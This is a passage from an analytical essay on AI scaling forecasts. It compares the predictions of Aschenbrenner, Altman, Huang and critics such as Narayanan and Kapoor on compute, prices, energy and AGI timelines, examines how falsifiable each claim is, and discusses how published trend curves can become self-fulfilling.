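His compute forecast also led him to a useful prediction about energy. He calculated that the largest cluster would need about 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, or more than a fifth of US electricity production. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, so he argued that natural gas was the fastest way to supply the power, despite the technology companies' climate pledges. The blogger Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt data centre, and that developers were planning more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in the United States. Aschenbrenner estimated the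 demand for power from the scaling curve, but he needed knowledge of the energy industry to predict that companies would turn to gas.

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. An investor can lose money by being wrong, which is a reason to forecast carefully, but can also profit if persuading others raises prices, long before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive in 2027. Readers can check his forecasts of compute and spending without trusting him, but they have to rely more on his judgement when he compares AI models to students at different school levels.

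### Statements by Altman and Huang

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Three Observations* in February 2025, when his company needed enormous sums for computing. He claims that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which would mean that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He cites scaling laws as support, but those describe loss, which falls by less with each tenfold increase in compute. Altman doesn't name a unit of intelligence, so no result can contradict the claim until someone chooses one.

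He also claims that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This is much easier to check, because developers publish their prices. As evidence, Altman cites a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. According to Situational Awareness, however, GPT-4o was only 6 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input text and 4 times cheaper for output. Altman's number fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from July 2024, which was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. The GPT-4o prices imply a yearly fall of three- to fivefold, and the GPT-4o mini prices imply one of 30- to 50-fold. A proper test would track the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed benchmark score.

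Altman's last observation is that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises steadily. He concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this claim, as a simple version shows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of intelligence, and that each unit multiplies the value of AI by $b$. Then

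$$V=b^{\log_{10}R}$$

where $R$ is spending and $V$ is value. If $b$ is 5, ten times the money buys five times the value, and investors should eventually stop. If $b$ is 20, they should spend more. Growth faster than exponential means that $b$ itself keeps rising. Altman gives no data for $b$, and nobody could find it from a loss curve.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI. At a trade show in January 2025, he described three scaling laws, under which models improve with more compute in pretraining, in post-training and while they answer. Researchers have published detailed measurements for pretraining. There is less public evidence for the other two. For example, OpenAI's graphs for its first reasoning model show scores rising with compute but don't give the amounts of compute.

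GPT-4.5's disappointing release a month later didn't weaken his argument, since reasoning models were improving quickly through the other two routes. But by that argument, customers would have reason to buy fewer chips only if all three routes stalled together.

| Claim | Quantity measured | Open data? | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: effective compute grows 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 | FLOP and efficiency | outside estimates | growth far below tenfold a year |
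| Aschenbrenner: AI researchers' work by 2027 | school levels | no | AI still can't do the work at the end of 2027 |
| Altman: intelligence follows the log of resources | none named | partly, for loss | nothing, without a chosen measure |
| Altman: costs fall tenfold a year | price per token | yes | a slower fall at a fixed test score |
| Altman: value grows faster than exponentially | none | no | nothing he specifies |
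| Huang: three routes turn compute into better AI | differs by route | partly | a lasting stall in all three |

Altman sells the product, but his claim about prices is easier to test than Aschenbrenner's claim about school levels, so the table doesn't show a clear divide between forecasters and salespeople. It matters more whether the graph and the conclusion concern the same quantity. In his first and last observations, Altman moves from a measured quantity to intelligence and then to economic value, and gives no data for either step.

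An extrapolation can also come with a proper warning. Epoch AI calculates that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, but adds that this is "not really a reasonable forecast". It uses the figure to argue that within that time, either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

### The critics' predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI scaling myths* in the same month as Aschenbrenner's essay. They argued that people misread scaling laws, because users care about what a model can do, not about its loss. This objection is sound and also applies to Altman's first observation.

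They also said that developers were already near the limit of high-quality training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and they estimated that transcribing all the speech on YouTube would yield much less, even including duplicates and poor material. The reports of slower progress in late 2024 seemed to confirm their worry, but progress on benchmarks then sped up as developers found gains in reinforcement learning that didn't require much more human text. Aschenbrenner had described the same shortage and warned of "a very real chance things stall out", but he guessed that the laboratories would solve it, which has so far been the better guess.

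The critics did well on model size. They saw strong commercial pressure towards smaller models, and the market moved that way for at least a year. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports several comparisons by the researcher Sara Hooker. In one, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. But total compute kept growing despite the smaller models, because the largest training runs got bigger and companies needed more chips to run the models.

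Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest prediction was that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". It has no date, and whether it proves true depends largely on what "alone" means. If a reasoning model could do everything a researcher can, supporters of scaling could say that reinforcement learning was another use of compute, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it was a new method. Their claim is therefore about as hard to refute as Huang's. They wrote that the trend would end, but did not claim to know when.

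### Confident claims without a curve

Bryan Caplan, the economist whose predictions all came true in Luu's review, made one of the clearest dismissive claims about AI. After GPT-3.5 got a D on his economics midterm, he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 got an A two months later. Caplan didn't use a trend, but his bet named an exam, a grade and a deadline, which made it easier to prove wrong than most forecasts based on graphs.

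Aschenbrenner also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who predicted in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" could not reason about physical interactions with the real world. Aschenbrenner says GPT-4 obviously did so a year later, though LeCun could answer that solving written puzzles is a different ability. Aschenbrenner chose these cases because the sceptics were wrong, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong in general.

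Andrew Feldman's promotional claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters did no better. The figure came from conversations rather than a measured trend, and his company, Cerebras, made chips for training very large models.

Other confident statements can't be scored. Marcus recalls in Fortune (2025) that after he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, Altman asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". OpenAI had already published scaling laws that would have been a better reply.

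### Curves that people work to fulfil

A published curve can change what it predicts. Gordon Moore observed a trend in the number of transistors on a chip, and from 1994 the industry's association used this trend, known as Moore's law, as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. A new chip needs new equipment, materials and designs at the same time, and a shared date let separate companies invest without waiting for each other. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore saying in 1996 that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believes it will fall behind if it doesn't keep up with the trend.

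Scaling laws can be used to justify spending on AI. A developer that expects a larger model to be better orders chips years before it has the revenue to pay for them, and investors who share that expectation provide the money. Aschenbrenner describes this process and expects investment to outpace revenue while companies bet that the next tenfold increase in scale will pay off. To support his claim that AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year, he points out that British railway investment in the 1840s added up to about 40% of a year's national output. That precedent makes the spending plausible but doesn't show that investors would earn their money back.

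When people act on a forecast of spending, its success becomes weaker evidence that the forecaster understood AI. Aschenbrenner's investment figures may have come true partly because many investors had seen similar graphs. Capability forecasts are harder to fulfill this way, because deciding to build a larger cluster doesn't determine what the model trained on it will be able to do. Similarly, the chip industry had a roadmap for clock speed, but heat kept companies from meeting it.

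Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies can make the same mistakes because they share social networks and incentives. They also give examples of data that was not fully independent of the companies. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released.

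Their own ratings don't fully deal with this problem. They give the highest grade for consistency and independence to three signals: compute trends, capital investment, and AGI forecasts moving to earlier dates. But investment pays for compute, and forecasters move their dates earlier when they see compute grow. If belief in scaling raises spending, all three signals can strengthen without any new evidence that AGI is close. Aschenbrenner makes a similar mistake when he supports his investment forecast with one from AMD, which sells AI chips and expected the market for them to reach $400 billion by 2027.

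Companies also can't keep a curve going indefinitely by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Their compute has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres.
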